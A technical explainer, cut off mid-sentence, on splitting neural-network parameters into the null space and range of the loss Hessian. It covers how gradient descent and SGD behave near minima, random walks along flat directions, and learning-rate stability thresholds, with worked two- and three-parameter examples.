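# Splitting parameters into the null space and range of the loss Hessian: training dynamics near minima

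## What are the null space and the range of a loss Hessian?

The null space and the range of a loss Hessian are two perpendicular sets of directions in the parameter space of a machine-learning model. Near a minimum of the training loss, the loss curves upward along directions in the range and is flat, to second order, along directions in the null space. Researchers separate the two because the parameters move differently in each during training. In a large neural network, the null space can make up most of the parameter space.

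### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model with d parameters (adjustable numbers, such as the connection weights of a neural network) corresponds to a point θ in d-dimensional space. Training searches for a point at which the model fits n examples well. Each example i has its own loss ℓᵢ(θ), a number that grows with the model's error on that example, and the training loss is the average:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

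The gradient ∇L is the vector of first derivatives of L, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes repeated steps the opposite way,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ),

where the learning rate η scales the step. Computing ∇L over all n examples is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the average gradient over a small random batch of B examples instead. In the version that Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, analyse, every set of B distinct examples is equally likely at each step. The batch gradient is therefore correct on average and usually wrong at any single step.

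At a minimum θ* the gradient is zero, so the shape of the loss nearby depends on second derivatives. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix that holds them, and near θ* it gives the approximation

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*).

The order of differentiation does not matter, so H is symmetric and therefore has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction v that H only scales, so Hv = λv. The eigenvalue λ measures the loss's curvature along v, and a step of length s from the minimum along v raises the loss by about ½λs². No eigenvalue can be negative at a minimum, since the loss would then fall along v, but some can be zero. Much of the older convergence theory for gradient methods assumed a non-degenerate Hessian, meaning one without zero eigenvalues. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) describes this assumption as significant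 and untested.

### Splitting a displacement into two parts

The null space of H is the set of all v with Hv = 0. The range is the set of all vectors of the form Hw, which is the span of the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalue. The two are perpendicular because H is symmetric: if Hv = 0 and u = Hw, then vᵀu = vᵀHw = (Hv)ᵀw = 0. Their dimensions add up to d, so any displacement from the minimum is a sum of one vector from each:

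θ − θ* = θ∥ + θ⊥,

with θ∥ in the null space and θ⊥ in the range. Only one such pair exists. If there were two, the difference between their null-space parts would lie in both subspaces at once, and a vector in both is perpendicular to itself and hence zero.

A formula for the two parts needs something like an inverse of H, which a matrix with zero eigenvalues does not have. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse H† is the usual substitute. For a symmetric matrix it keeps the eigenvectors, replaces every non-zero eigenvalue λ by 1/λ, and leaves the zeros alone. In the product HH† each non-zero eigenvalue then meets its own reciprocal and becomes 1, while the zeros remain 0. So HH† keeps whatever lies in the range and deletes the rest, and I − HH†, where I is the identity matrix, does the reverse:

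θ⊥ = HH†(θ − θ*),  θ∥ = (I − HH†)(θ − θ*).

Because Hθ∥ = 0, the null-space part drops out of the quadratic approximation altogether, which becomes L(θ*) + ½ θ⊥ᵀHθ⊥.

Numerical eigenvalues of real networks are seldom exactly zero, so computing a null space requires choosing a cut-off. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) count a direction as flat when its eigenvalue is below a set fraction of the largest one, and this fraction varies between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ across their experiments. Eigenvectors with small but non-zero eigenvalues are called near-null directions. They belong to the range by definition, but the gradient along them is so small that the parameters may not converge in these directions within any realistic training run.

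The split also depends on the inner product used to measure lengths and angles in parameter space. As Arjevani (2026) points out in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, the null space is the same for every inner product, but the eigenvalues change. The null space's perpendicular complement changes too. Plain gradient descent and SGD use the Euclidean inner product, so the split is unambiguous for them.

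### A two-parameter example

The smallest useful example has two parameters, x and y, and the loss

L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)².

It describes a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, trained to map the input 1 to the output 1. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem with vectors in place of x and y and an arbitrary positive target.

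The loss is zero wherever xy = 1, so the minimizers form a hyperbola. The gradient is (xy − 1) times the vector (y, x). Differentiating again gives a Hessian with y² and x² on the diagonal and 2xy − 1 in both other places. On the hyperbola 2xy − 1 equals 1, which is also xy, and H becomes the outer product of (y, x) with itself:

H = (y, x)ᵀ(y, x).

This matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, x² + y², with eigenvector (y, x), and it sends the perpendicular vector (x, −y) to zero. Its range is therefore the line spanned by (y, x), and its null space is the line spanned by (x, −y). Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for vectors x and y, where the largest eigenvalue is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² and the smallest is 0.

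| Minimum (x, y) | Non-zero eigenvalue | Range direction | Null direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (2, ½) | 4.25 | (½, 2) | (2, −½) |
| (4, ¼) | 16.0625 | (¼, 4) | (4, −¼) |

All three points fit the data perfectly, but their curvatures differ by a factor of eight. The minimum is flattest when x and y are equal and gets sharper as they move apart. The directions of the null space and range also change, so a split computed at one minimum is not correct at another.

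At (2, ½), the projector HH† is the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (4, 16), divided by 17. It splits the displacement (0.17, 0) into a range part (0.01, 0.04) and a null part (0.16, −0.04). The full displacement raises the loss to 0.0036. The null part is four times as long as the range part, but moving along it alone, to (2.16, 0.46), raises the loss to only 0.00002.

That last number is small but not zero, because the null direction is tangent to the hyperbola and the hyperbola bends away from it. Huang and colleagues note that in networks, too, a step along an exactly flat eigenvector can still change the loss through higher-order terms, since the Hessian describes the loss only to second order. The second derivatives also change off the hyperbola. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) gives the Hessian for any loss that depends only on the product of two parameters, and in the present case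 its determinant is (1 − xy)(3xy − 1). The formerly flat direction therefore has slightly negative curvature where xy is slightly above 1 and slightly positive curvature where xy is slightly below 1.

### Why large models have large null spaces

This simple model has one flat direction out of two. In large networks, flat directions can outnumber curved ones many times over, mainly because the parameters can far outnumber the equations they must satisfy to fit the training data.

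Suppose the model has C outputs, write fᵢ(θ) for its output on example i and tᵢ for the target, and take the squared loss ℓᵢ = ½‖fᵢ(θ) − tᵢ‖². Let Jᵢ be the Jacobian, the C × d matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual outputs. Two rounds of differentiation give

∇²ℓᵢ = JᵢᵀJᵢ + Σ_c (fᵢ,c − tᵢ,c) ∇²fᵢ,c,

where c runs over the outputs. The average of the first term over the examples is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The errors multiply everything in the second term, so it vanishes when the model fits every example exactly. At zero training error, then,

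H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ,

an average of outer products of output gradients. For any direction v this yields vᵀHv = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Jᵢv‖², which is zero only if Jᵢv = 0 for every example. The null space therefore has a concrete meaning here. It contains the parameter changes that leave every output on every training example the same, to first order.

The condition Jᵢv = 0 for all i is a set of nC linear equations in d unknowns, so H has rank at most nC and its null space has dimension at least d − nC. For a single output and more parameters than examples, *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) gives the exact count of n positive eigenvalues and d − n zeros. Its sequel for several outputs, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), gives the set of global minima as a smooth manifold of dimension d − nC. Both results fit the hyperbola, where d = 2, n = 1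 and C = 1, so d − nC = 1. The null space has dimension exactly d − nC only if the equations are independent. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) therefore require the gradients of the n outputs to be linearly independent at every minimizer.

In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 images. It has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units, 10 outputs and no bias terms, so it has 3,072 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 410,880 weights. If a network of this shape fitted 1,000 images exactly under squared loss, H would have rank at most 1,000 × 10 = 10,000. The null space would then have at least 400,880 dimensions, or 97.6 per cent of the parameter space.

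Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that compares predicted class probabilities with the correct class. For this loss, *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) gives the same bound of nC on the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) gives a tighter bound, n times the rank of the loss's Hessian with respect to the network's outputs. That Hessian has rank one for the binary classifier in the paper's experiments. With cross-entropy, an overparameterized network (one with more parameters than it needs to fit its data) can keep lowering the loss forever without reaching a minimum, so Mulayoff and Michaeli ran their experiments with squared loss.

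The counting bound no longer guarantees any flat directions once the equations outnumber the weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which with 10 outputs makes 500,000 equations, more than the 410,880 weights. Arjevani stresses that large null spaces persist with more samples than parameters, and even for the expected loss over the whole data distribution. So something other than a shortage of data must produce them.

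Continuous symmetries are one such source. Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all incoming weights of a ReLU unit by some a > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by a doesn't change the function the network computes. The two-parameter example has this symmetry too, since (ax, y/a) has the same product as (x, y). The derivative of (ax, y/a) with respect to a at a = 1 is (x, −y), the null direction found above.

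A continuous symmetry moves a minimum along a curve of equally good minima, and the gradient is zero at every point of that curve. Differentiating ∇L = 0 along the curve gives Hφ′ = 0, where φ′ is the curve's direction. Each independent continuous symmetry therefore contributes one zero eigenvalue. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) places this fact within a wider theory of how symmetries constrain training. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, but this symmetry is discrete, so it gives no curve to differentiate along and contributes no zero eigenvalue.

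Kühn and Rosenow work out how many zero eigenvalues symmetry can produce. Their two-layer linear network has 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, hence 460 weights. They average its loss over random Gaussian inputs, so none of the zeros come from having too little data. Inserting any invertible 20 × 20 matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the network's output unchanged, which makes 400 directions exactly flat. The remaining 60 match the 60 entries of the single 3 × 20 matrix that the network computes. When they replace the linear hidden units with ReLUs, only the 20 rescalings of individual hidden units remain exact symmetries. The other 380 directions gain curvature, most of them very little, and so become near-null.

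In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) derive exact formulas for the Hessian rank of deep linear networks. They find that their bounds also estimate the numerical rank well for ReLU and tanh networks.

The share of this flatness that symmetry explains is less settled. Kühn and Rosenow attribute the large number of near-zero eigenvalues to symmetries that the nonlinearity breaks only weakly. Arjevani reports that exact symmetries of the weights generally explain a vanishing fraction of the null space in the networks he studies, and looks instead to hidden symmetries of the network's derivative combined with those of the data. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kühn and Rosenow rely mainly on approximate symmetries and Arjevani's objection is to exact ones.

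### Interpolating and regular minima

H is an average over all training examples, but each SGD step uses only some of them. Two training sets can have the same H at the same minimum even though their individual examples have quite different gradients and Hessians. Mulayoff and Michaeli therefore define two classes of minimum using conditions on individual examples. At an interpolating minimum, every example has zero gradient and a positive semi-definite Hessian (one without negative eigenvalues). At a regular minimum, every per-example Hessian is still positive semi-definite, but the per-example gradients only have to average to zero.

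A model with zero error under squared loss is at an interpolating minimum, because each example's gradient is Jᵢᵀ times an error of zero and its Hessian is JᵢᵀJᵢ. Linear regression on noisy labels is the standard example of a minimum that is regular but not interpolating. The fitted line misses most of the points, but the Hessian has no error term because the outputs are linear in the parameters.

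A nonlinear model that fails to fit its data may satisfy neither definition. Suppose we replace the single target 1 in the two-parameter example with two examples whose targets are ½ and 3/2. The average loss is then ½(xy − 1)² + ⅛, which has the same hyperbola of minimizers and the same H. On the hyperbola, the gradients of the two examples are ½(y, x) and −½(y, x), which cancel. But the Hessian of the first example has determinant 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so it has a negative eigenvalue and the minimum is not regular. Theorems that assume regularity therefore do not cover all neural networks that fail to fit their training data.

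Splitting parameters into θ∥ and θ⊥ helps answer two questions about training. The first is whether training is stable, meaning that the parameters stay near a given minimum at a given learning rate. This depends on curvature, so it mostly concerns θ⊥. The second is which of many equally good minima training ends at, which concerns θ∥. These minima can give different outputs on new inputs. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, trained small ReLU networks on the same twelve points from five random starting positions. All five networks reached zero training error but computed visibly different functions between the points.

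## Why does the split simplify the analysis of training?

Near a minimum, the training update splits into separate updates for θ∥ and θ⊥, each much easier to study than the whole. For gradient descent, this separation follows from the quadratic approximation of the loss. For SGD, it also requires a condition on the individual training examples, which interpolating and regular minima satisfy by definition.

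### The linearized update

Mulayoff and Michaeli consider the full dynamics of SGD intractable in most cases, so they study an approximation that is accurate close to a minimum θ*. They replace each example's loss by its second-order expansion,

ℓᵢ(θ) ≈ ℓᵢ(θ*) + gᵢᵀ(θ − θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀHᵢ(θ − θ*),

where gᵢ and Hᵢ are the gradient and Hessian of example i at θ*. The gradient of this expansion is gᵢ + Hᵢ(θ − θ*), which is linear in the parameters. Write δₜ = θₜ − θ* for the displacement after t steps, and let ĝₜ and Ĥₜ be the averages of gᵢ and Hᵢ over the batch at step t. An SGD step is then

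δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηĤₜ)δₜ − ηĝₜ.

Researchers call this recursion the linearized dynamics. The batch determines both ĝₜ, which pushes the parameters in the same direction wherever they are, and Ĥₜ, which sets how strongly the batch pulls them back towards θ*. Over the whole training set, the gradients average to zero because θ* is a minimum, and the Hessians average to H. For linear regression with squared loss, the recursion is exact because the loss is quadratic.

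### Gradient descent

Gradient descent uses every example at every step, so the recursion reduces to δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)δₜ. If v is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the component of δ along v by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps that component is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value.

In the null space λ is zero, so the factor is 1 and the component never changes. In the range the factor lies between −1 and 1 as long as η is below 2/λ, and the component shrinks towards zero. If η is below 2/λ for the largest eigenvalue, all of θ⊥ shrinks to zero and training ends at θ* + θ∥₀, where θ∥₀ is the null part of the starting displacement. Two runs with the same θ∥₀ therefore end at the same point, even if they start with different θ⊥.

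Near-null directions fall between these cases. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, each step multiplies the component by 0.99999, so after 10,000 steps it still has about 90 per cent of its starting length.

We can test the approximation on the two-parameter loss ½(xy − 1)². The displacement of the starting point (2.17, 0.5) from the minimum (2, ½) has null-space component (0.16, −0.04). The linearized recursion preserves this component and shrinks the rest to zero, so it predicts an end point of (2.16, 0.46). Gradient descent on the true loss with η = 0.1 ends at (2.162, 0.463). The small difference comes from the curvature of the hyperbola xy = 1, where the loss is minimized.

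Suppose we want to solve the linear least-squares problem Ax = b, where A has fewer rows than columns and many solutions exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this problem under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Every gradient is a combination of the rows of A, which are perpendicular to the null space, so training never changes the null component of x. A run that starts at the origin therefore ends at the solution with no null component, which has the smallest Euclidean norm of all the solutions. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared norm, approaches the same solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient flow reaches it without a penalty, but a run that starts with a nonzero null component keeps that component and ends at a longer solution.

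### Why minibatches do not mix the two parts

An SGD step uses Ĥₜ in place of H, and Ĥₜ changes from batch to batch. Nothing so far prevents a single batch from having curvature along a direction in which the full loss is flat. In that case, a displacement in the null space would produce a force that could push the parameters into the range, and the split would be of little use.

Positive semi-definite per-example Hessians rule this out. Let v be in the null space of H. Since H is the average of the Hᵢ,

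0 = vᵀHv = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵀHᵢv.

If every Hᵢ is positive semi-definite, every term vᵀHᵢv in the sum is non-negative. Non-negative numbers average to zero only if each is zero, so vᵀHᵢv = 0 for every example.

The condition vᵀHᵢv = 0 implies that Hᵢv = 0. Let w₁, w₂, … be orthonormal eigenvectors of Hᵢ with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …. Then vᵀHᵢv = Σₖ μₖ(wₖᵀv)². All the μₖ are non-negative, so the sum is zero only if v has no component along any eigenvector with μₖ > 0, which means v is in the null space of Hᵢ. A direction that is flat for the average loss is therefore flat for every example, and the null space of H is the intersection of the null spaces of all the Hᵢ.

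The same fact works in the other direction. For any vector u, vᵀ(Hᵢu) = (Hᵢv)ᵀu = 0, so Hᵢu is perpendicular to the null space and lies in the range. Every batch Hessian Ĥₜ therefore deletes θ∥ and returns only range vectors. Projecting the recursion onto each subspace gives

θ∥ₜ₊₁ = θ∥ₜ − ηĝ∥ₜ,

θ⊥ₜ₊₁ = (I − ηĤₜ)θ⊥ₜ − ηĝ⊥ₜ,

where ĝ∥ₜ and ĝ⊥ₜ are the null and range parts of the batch gradient at θ*. Neither equation contains the other part. The two can still be correlated, because the same batch supplies both ĝ∥ₜ and ĝ⊥ₜ, but the position of one has no influence on the motion of the other.

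The argument holds for each example separately, so it does not depend on how the batches are sampled. It therefore also covers the scheme in *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry* (Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues, 2024), where each example enters the batch independently with probability B/n. Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues assume that θ* is a local minimum of every example's loss, which makes every Hᵢ positive semi-definite. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) treats the special case of squared loss with one output and zero training error, where each example's loss has curvature in only one direction.

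The split can greatly reduce the number of dimensions to analyze. If the network with 410,880 weights from the previous section fit 1,000 images exactly, the range would have at most 10,000 dimensions. Only those dimensions would matter for whether the parameters stay close to that minimum.

### When an example has negative curvature

The proof fails if some Hᵢ has a negative eigenvalue, because the terms vᵀHᵢv can then cancel without being zero. This happens for the two-parameter loss with targets ½ and 3/2. At the minimum (1, 1), the null direction is v = (1, −1), and the two examples give H₁v = −½v and H₂v = ½v. These average to zero, but each example's loss has curvature along v.

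With batches of one example, SGD multiplies the null part by 1 + η/2 or 1 − η/2 with equal probability. These factors average 1, so the mean of θ∥ stays constant, but its mean square grows by a factor of 1 + η²/4 at every step. For η = 0.1 this factor is 1.0025, which gives a twelvefold increase after 1,000 steps. In most runs, though, the null part shrinks, because one step of each kind multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. After 500 steps of each kind, it has 29 per cent of its starting length. The growth in the mean square comes from a small number of runs with more upward than downward steps.

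The two parts at least remain separate at (1, 1), but they mix at (2, ½). The null direction there is v = (2, −½), and H₁v = (−0.25, 1), which has a null part of about (−0.47, 0.12) and a range part of about (0.22, 0.88). So whenever SGD draws the first example, a displacement along v moves the parameters partly into the range, up the walls of the valley. That example's curvature also turns displacements in the range into motion along the null space.

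Zero training error rules out such cases only at the minimum itself. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) notes that, under fairly general conditions, every neighbourhood of a global minimum contains points where the Hessian of a machine-learning loss is not positive semi-definite. In the two-parameter loss, for instance, the Hessian at (2.17, 0.5) has eigenvalues of about 5.0 and −0.04. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) reports the same effect in training, where directions that are flat at the minimum pick up small negative curvature when the training loss is not quite zero. In the paper's experiment, the sum of the negative eigenvalues grew linearly with the loss. The linearized recursion omits this negative curvature because it fixes every Hᵢ at its value at θ*, so it is most reliable once training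 has driven the errors close to zero.

### What SGD does in the null space

With the two updates separated, Mulayoff and Michaeli can describe θ∥ almost completely. Their results differ in how much they assume about the minimum.

The mean of θ∥ stays at its starting value at any minimum where the loss is twice differentiable. This result does not need the decoupling proof. Each batch is independent of the current parameters, so averaging the recursion over batches replaces Ĥₜ with H and ĝₜ with zero, and the mean of the parameters follows gradient descent exactly. This is why the mean of θ∥ also stayed constant in the example with negative curvature.

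At an interpolating minimum every gᵢ is zero, so the equation for θ∥ reduces to θ∥ₜ₊₁ = θ∥ₜ. As with gradient descent, the null part keeps its initial value, whatever batches SGD draws. If η is small enough for θ⊥ to converge, the end point therefore has the same null part as the starting point.

At a regular minimum the individual gradients need not vanish. If some gᵢ has a null part g∥ᵢ, each step adds a random push to θ∥, and nothing in the update pulls it back. The pushes average to zero and are independent from step to step, so θ∥ performs a random walk without drift. To see how far it goes, take the squared length of both sides of the update. The cross term averages to zero, since θ∥ₜ depends only on earlier batches, and this leaves

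E‖θ∥ₜ‖² = E‖θ∥₀‖² + tη²p · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g∥ᵢ‖²,  with p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)).

The expected squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps if and only if at least one per-example gradient has a component in the null space and the batch is smaller than the full data set. The theorem does not establish whether gradients in real networks have such components.

The factor p depends on the batch size B. It equals 1 for batches of one example and 0 for the full training set, and it is close to 1/B when the data set is much larger than the batch. For 50,000 examples and batches of 128, p is about 0.0078. Doubling the learning rate quadruples the variance that each step adds, and doubling the batch size roughly halves it.

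The formula assumes independent batches, but training code commonly shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch (one pass over the training set). In the linearized recursion, if the batches divide the data evenly, the updates to θ∥ over an epoch then sum to −(η/B) Σᵢ g∥ᵢ, which is zero because the gradients average to zero. So θ∥ moves within an epoch but returns to its starting point by the end. The random walk therefore comes partly from assuming independent batches, which theorists do for convenience.

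"Without limit" also applies only to the linearized recursion. A real network that moved far enough from θ* would reach a region with a different Hessian, where the expansion around θ* no longer describes the loss. Even close to θ*, third derivatives of the loss can cause systematic changes in θ∥ that the recursion omits.

### An example with three parameters

Take a linear model with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ and two training examples with inputs a₁ = (1, 1, 0) and a₂ = (1, −1, 0) and targets 2 and 0. The squared losses are ½(a₁ᵀθ − 2)² and ½(a₂ᵀθ)². Both errors are zero when θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, whatever θ₃ is, so the minimizers form a line and all of them interpolate the data.

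The per-example Hessians are H₁ = a₁a₁ᵀ and H₂ = a₂a₂ᵀ. Their upper left blocks have the rows (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), (−1, 1), and all other entries are zero. The average is

H = diag(1, 1, 0).

The null space of H is the θ₃ axis. Each example's loss is flat in the plane of directions perpendicular to its input, and the two planes meet only in the θ₃ axis. This illustrates the intersection property from the decoupling proof.

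Suppose training starts at (2, 1, 3), where both errors are 1, with η = 0.1. Gradient descent multiplies both errors by 0.9 at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 0.00003. SGD with one example per step multiplies the error of the example it draws by 1 − 2η = 0.8 and does not change the other error, because a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. After 100 steps with 50 draws of each example, both errors are about 0.00001. The two algorithms take different paths through the (θ₁, θ₂) plane, but both approach (1, 1, 3) because neither changes θ₃. From the origin, both would approach (1, 1, 0), the solution of smallest norm.

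Suppose we now add cθ₃ to the first loss and −cθ₃ to the second. The terms cancel in the average, so the training loss and H don't change. The per-example Hessians don't change either, because the new terms are linear. Only the per-example gradients at the minimum change, to (0, 0, c) and (0, 0, −c). The minimum is still regular but no longer interpolating. Moving along θ₃ now lowers one example's loss and raises the other's by the same amount. Mulayoff and Michaeli describe regular minima in general as ones where the examples can disagree to first order but not to second order.

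With B = 1, every step moves θ₃ by −ηc or +ηc with equal probability. The steps are independent, so after t steps the variance of θ₃ is tη²c². The general formula gives the same result, since n = 2 and B = 1 make p = 1, and the average of ‖g∥ᵢ‖² is c². For η = 0.1, c = 1 and t = 100, the variance is 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1. After 10,000 steps it is 100, so θ₃ is typically about 10 from its starting value. θ₁, θ₂ and the training loss converge as before. With B = 2, the pushes on θ₃ cancel within each batch, so it does not move.

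In a curved direction, the variance from noise of the same size can level off instead of growing with every step. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) analyzes a model with a single parameter x and two data points, 1 and −1, where the training loss has curvature 1. Single-example SGD gives xₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)xₜ ± η, so each step contains a random push of size η, as in the θ₃ example with c = 1. The factor 1 − η shrinks the effect of every past push, and the variance settles at η/(2 − η), or about 0.053 for η = 0.1. The variance of the flat coordinate passes this value after six steps.

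### What goes wrong without the split

A common stability criterion is that the expected squared distance E‖θₜ − θ*‖² stays bounded. Because the two parts are perpendicular, this distance is the sum of E‖θ∥ₜ‖² and E‖θ⊥ₜ‖². In the three-parameter example with the linear terms, the null part adds η²c² at every step, so the sum grows without limit for every positive learning rate. By this criterion, the minimum is unstable at any learning rate, even though the training loss falls to zero for the learning rates in the example. The total also can't be used to find the largest stable learning rate, which is usually the goal of a stability analysis and depends only on θ⊥. Mulayoff and Michaeli therefore place their stability condition on θ⊥ and treat the random walk separately.

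The problem appears even without noise. A standard test for the stability of a fixed point requires every eigenvalue of the update matrix to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. For gradient descent this matrix is I − ηH, and each null direction gives it an eigenvalue of exactly 1. In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025) observe that an overparameterized model can therefore never pass the test, and they apply it only to the matrix restricted to the range. They also change the definition of stability, because gradient descent near θ* converges to θ* itself only from starting points with no null displacement, and these points have zero volume in parameter space. Their criterion is whether a set of starting points with positive volume leads to minima arbitrarily close to θ*.

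Long-run averages run into the same difficulty. If all examples share the Hessian H, a steady covariance S of the displacement has to satisfy

S = (I − ηH)S(I − ηH) + η²Σ,

where Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise. Projecting both sides onto the null space removes H and leaves S∥ = S∥ + η²Σ∥, where S∥ and Σ∥ are the null-space blocks of the two matrices. This equation has a solution only if Σ∥ = 0. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* accordingly assumes that the noise has no null component. It then relaxes the assumption and states that the covariance also stays finite if the null component is small, of order η. The equation does not support this. A small Σ∥ slows the random walk but does not stop it, and under independent sampling the variance still grows in proportion to t.

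Some stability analyses do not need an explicit split. Dexter and colleagues multiply the random update matrices of successive steps and check whether the expected norm of the product goes to infinity. They consider only minima that all examples share, so every update matrix leaves the null vectors of H unchanged. When H has a null space, the norm therefore never falls below 1, but the null space cannot make it diverge. If the criterion instead required the norm to converge to zero, no overparameterized model could meet it.

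*The alignment property of SGD noise* defines stability using the loss instead of the distance. A minimum is stable if the expected loss under the linearized dynamics never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value. The quadratic loss does not depend on θ∥, so this definition ignores the null space without a projection. By this definition, the three-parameter example with the linear terms is stable at η = 0.1, but tracking only the loss would not reveal that θ₃ is wandering.

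## Which directions limit the learning rate?

Only directions in the range limit the learning rate, so adding exactly flat (null) directions to a model doesn't change its largest stable step. For gradient descent, the sharpest direction sets the limit. For SGD, it also depends on how much the curvature varies between batches, and a direction that is nearly flat on average can determine the limit.

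### One curved direction

Let x be the displacement along a single eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, give each batch a random curvature h, with mean λ and variance V_h, and an independent random gradient g, with mean 0 and variance V_g. An SGD step is then xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)xₜ − ηg. Squaring both sides and averaging over batches gives

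E[xₜ₊₁²] = (1 − 2ηλ + η²(λ² + V_h)) E[xₜ²] + η²V_g.

Without gradient noise, the mean square stays bounded if the factor in brackets is at most 1, which means

η ≤ 2λ/(λ² + V_h).

With gradient noise the inequality must be strict. The mean square then settles where each step removes as much as the noise adds:

E[x²] → ηV_g / (λ(2 − ηλ) − ηV_h).

Gradient descent has V_h = 0, which gives the limit 2/λ. Any variation in curvature between batches lowers this limit. Suppose that h is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that λ = 1 and V_h = 1. Gradient descent is stable for learning rates up to 2, but SGD only up to 1, because above 1 every batch with h = 2 lengthens the displacement, while batches with h = 0 leave it unchanged.

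In a null direction, λ is 0. At interpolating and regular minima, every batch loss also has zero curvature in that direction, so V_h is 0. The factor in brackets then equals 1 for every learning rate η, and only the random walk from gradient noise remains. At other minima V_h can be positive, as in the earlier example with targets ½ and 3/2, making the factor exceed 1 for every η.

Many theories replace SGD with a Langevin equation, a continuous-time model in which random forces push a particle around a fixed landscape. Ignashin and colleagues show that the standard version gives the stability condition ηV_h < 2λ, which lacks the λ² term in the condition for SGD. When the curvature is constant, this condition puts no limit on the learning rate. In the example with h equal to 0 or 2, it gives a limit of 2 instead of 1. At learning rates between 1 and 2, the variance in the Langevin model settles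 to a finite value, while the variance of SGD grows exponentially.

### The threshold in many dimensions

With many parameters, the mean square becomes a matrix, Sₜ = E[δₜδₜᵀ], whose diagonal entries add up to the expected squared distance from the minimum. At an interpolating minimum an SGD step is δₜ₊₁ = Aₜδₜ with Aₜ = I − ηĤₜ. Each batch is independent of the current position, so

Sₜ₊₁ = E[AₜSₜAₜ].

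Stacking the columns of S into one long vector, vec(S), makes this an ordinary linear recursion. The Kronecker product M ⊗ M is the d² × d² matrix that turns vec(S) into vec(MSM) when M is symmetric, so vec(Sₜ₊₁) = Q vec(Sₜ) with Q = E[Aₜ ⊗ Aₜ]. Expanding the product gives

Q = I − 2ηC + η²D,

C = ½(H ⊗ I + I ⊗ H),

D = (1 − p) H ⊗ H + p · (1/n) Σᵢ Hᵢ ⊗ Hᵢ,

where p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)) is the same batch-size factor as in the random walk. C turns S into ½(HS + SH), and D turns S into a mixture of HSH and the average of HᵢSHᵢ. They play the roles of λ and λ² + V_h in the one-dimensional factor.

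Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the mean square of θ⊥ stays bounded at an interpolating minimum if and only if

η ≤ 2/λmax(C†D),

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. At a regular minimum the threshold is the same, except that their theorem does not settle the case of exact equality.

The hard step in the proof is showing that a bound on Q over all vectors is no stricter than necessary, even though the second-moment matrix S is always positive semi-definite. Mulayoff and Michaeli show this by proving that the largest eigenvalue of Q is also the largest in absolute value and has a positive semi-definite matrix among its eigenvectors. The condition is therefore that uᵀQu ≤ 1 for every unit vector u. Substituting the formula for Q gives η uᵀDu ≤ 2uᵀCu, so the threshold is the smallest ratio 2uᵀCu/uᵀDu.

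The condition uses the pseudo-inverse C† because C has no ordinary inverse when H has a null space. C has an eigenvalue ½(λⱼ + λₖ) for each pair of eigenvectors of H, which is 0 when both are null directions. D also maps such a pair to zero, because every Hᵢ maps the null vectors of H to zero, so the pair does not limit the learning rate η and C† discards it. If only one eigenvector is null, the eigenvalue of C is positive but D still maps the pair to zero, so η is again unrestricted. Only pairs with both eigenvectors in the range of H can limit η. Enlarging the null space therefore adds rows and columns to Q but does not change λmax(C†D).

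For the classifier with 410,880 weights, Q would have about 1.7 × 10¹¹ rows. If it fitted 1,000 images exactly, the range block would have at most 10⁸, which is still too many to handle directly. Mulayoff and Michaeli therefore derive cheaper conditions that every stable learning rate must satisfy. For any unit vector v with vᵀHv > 0,

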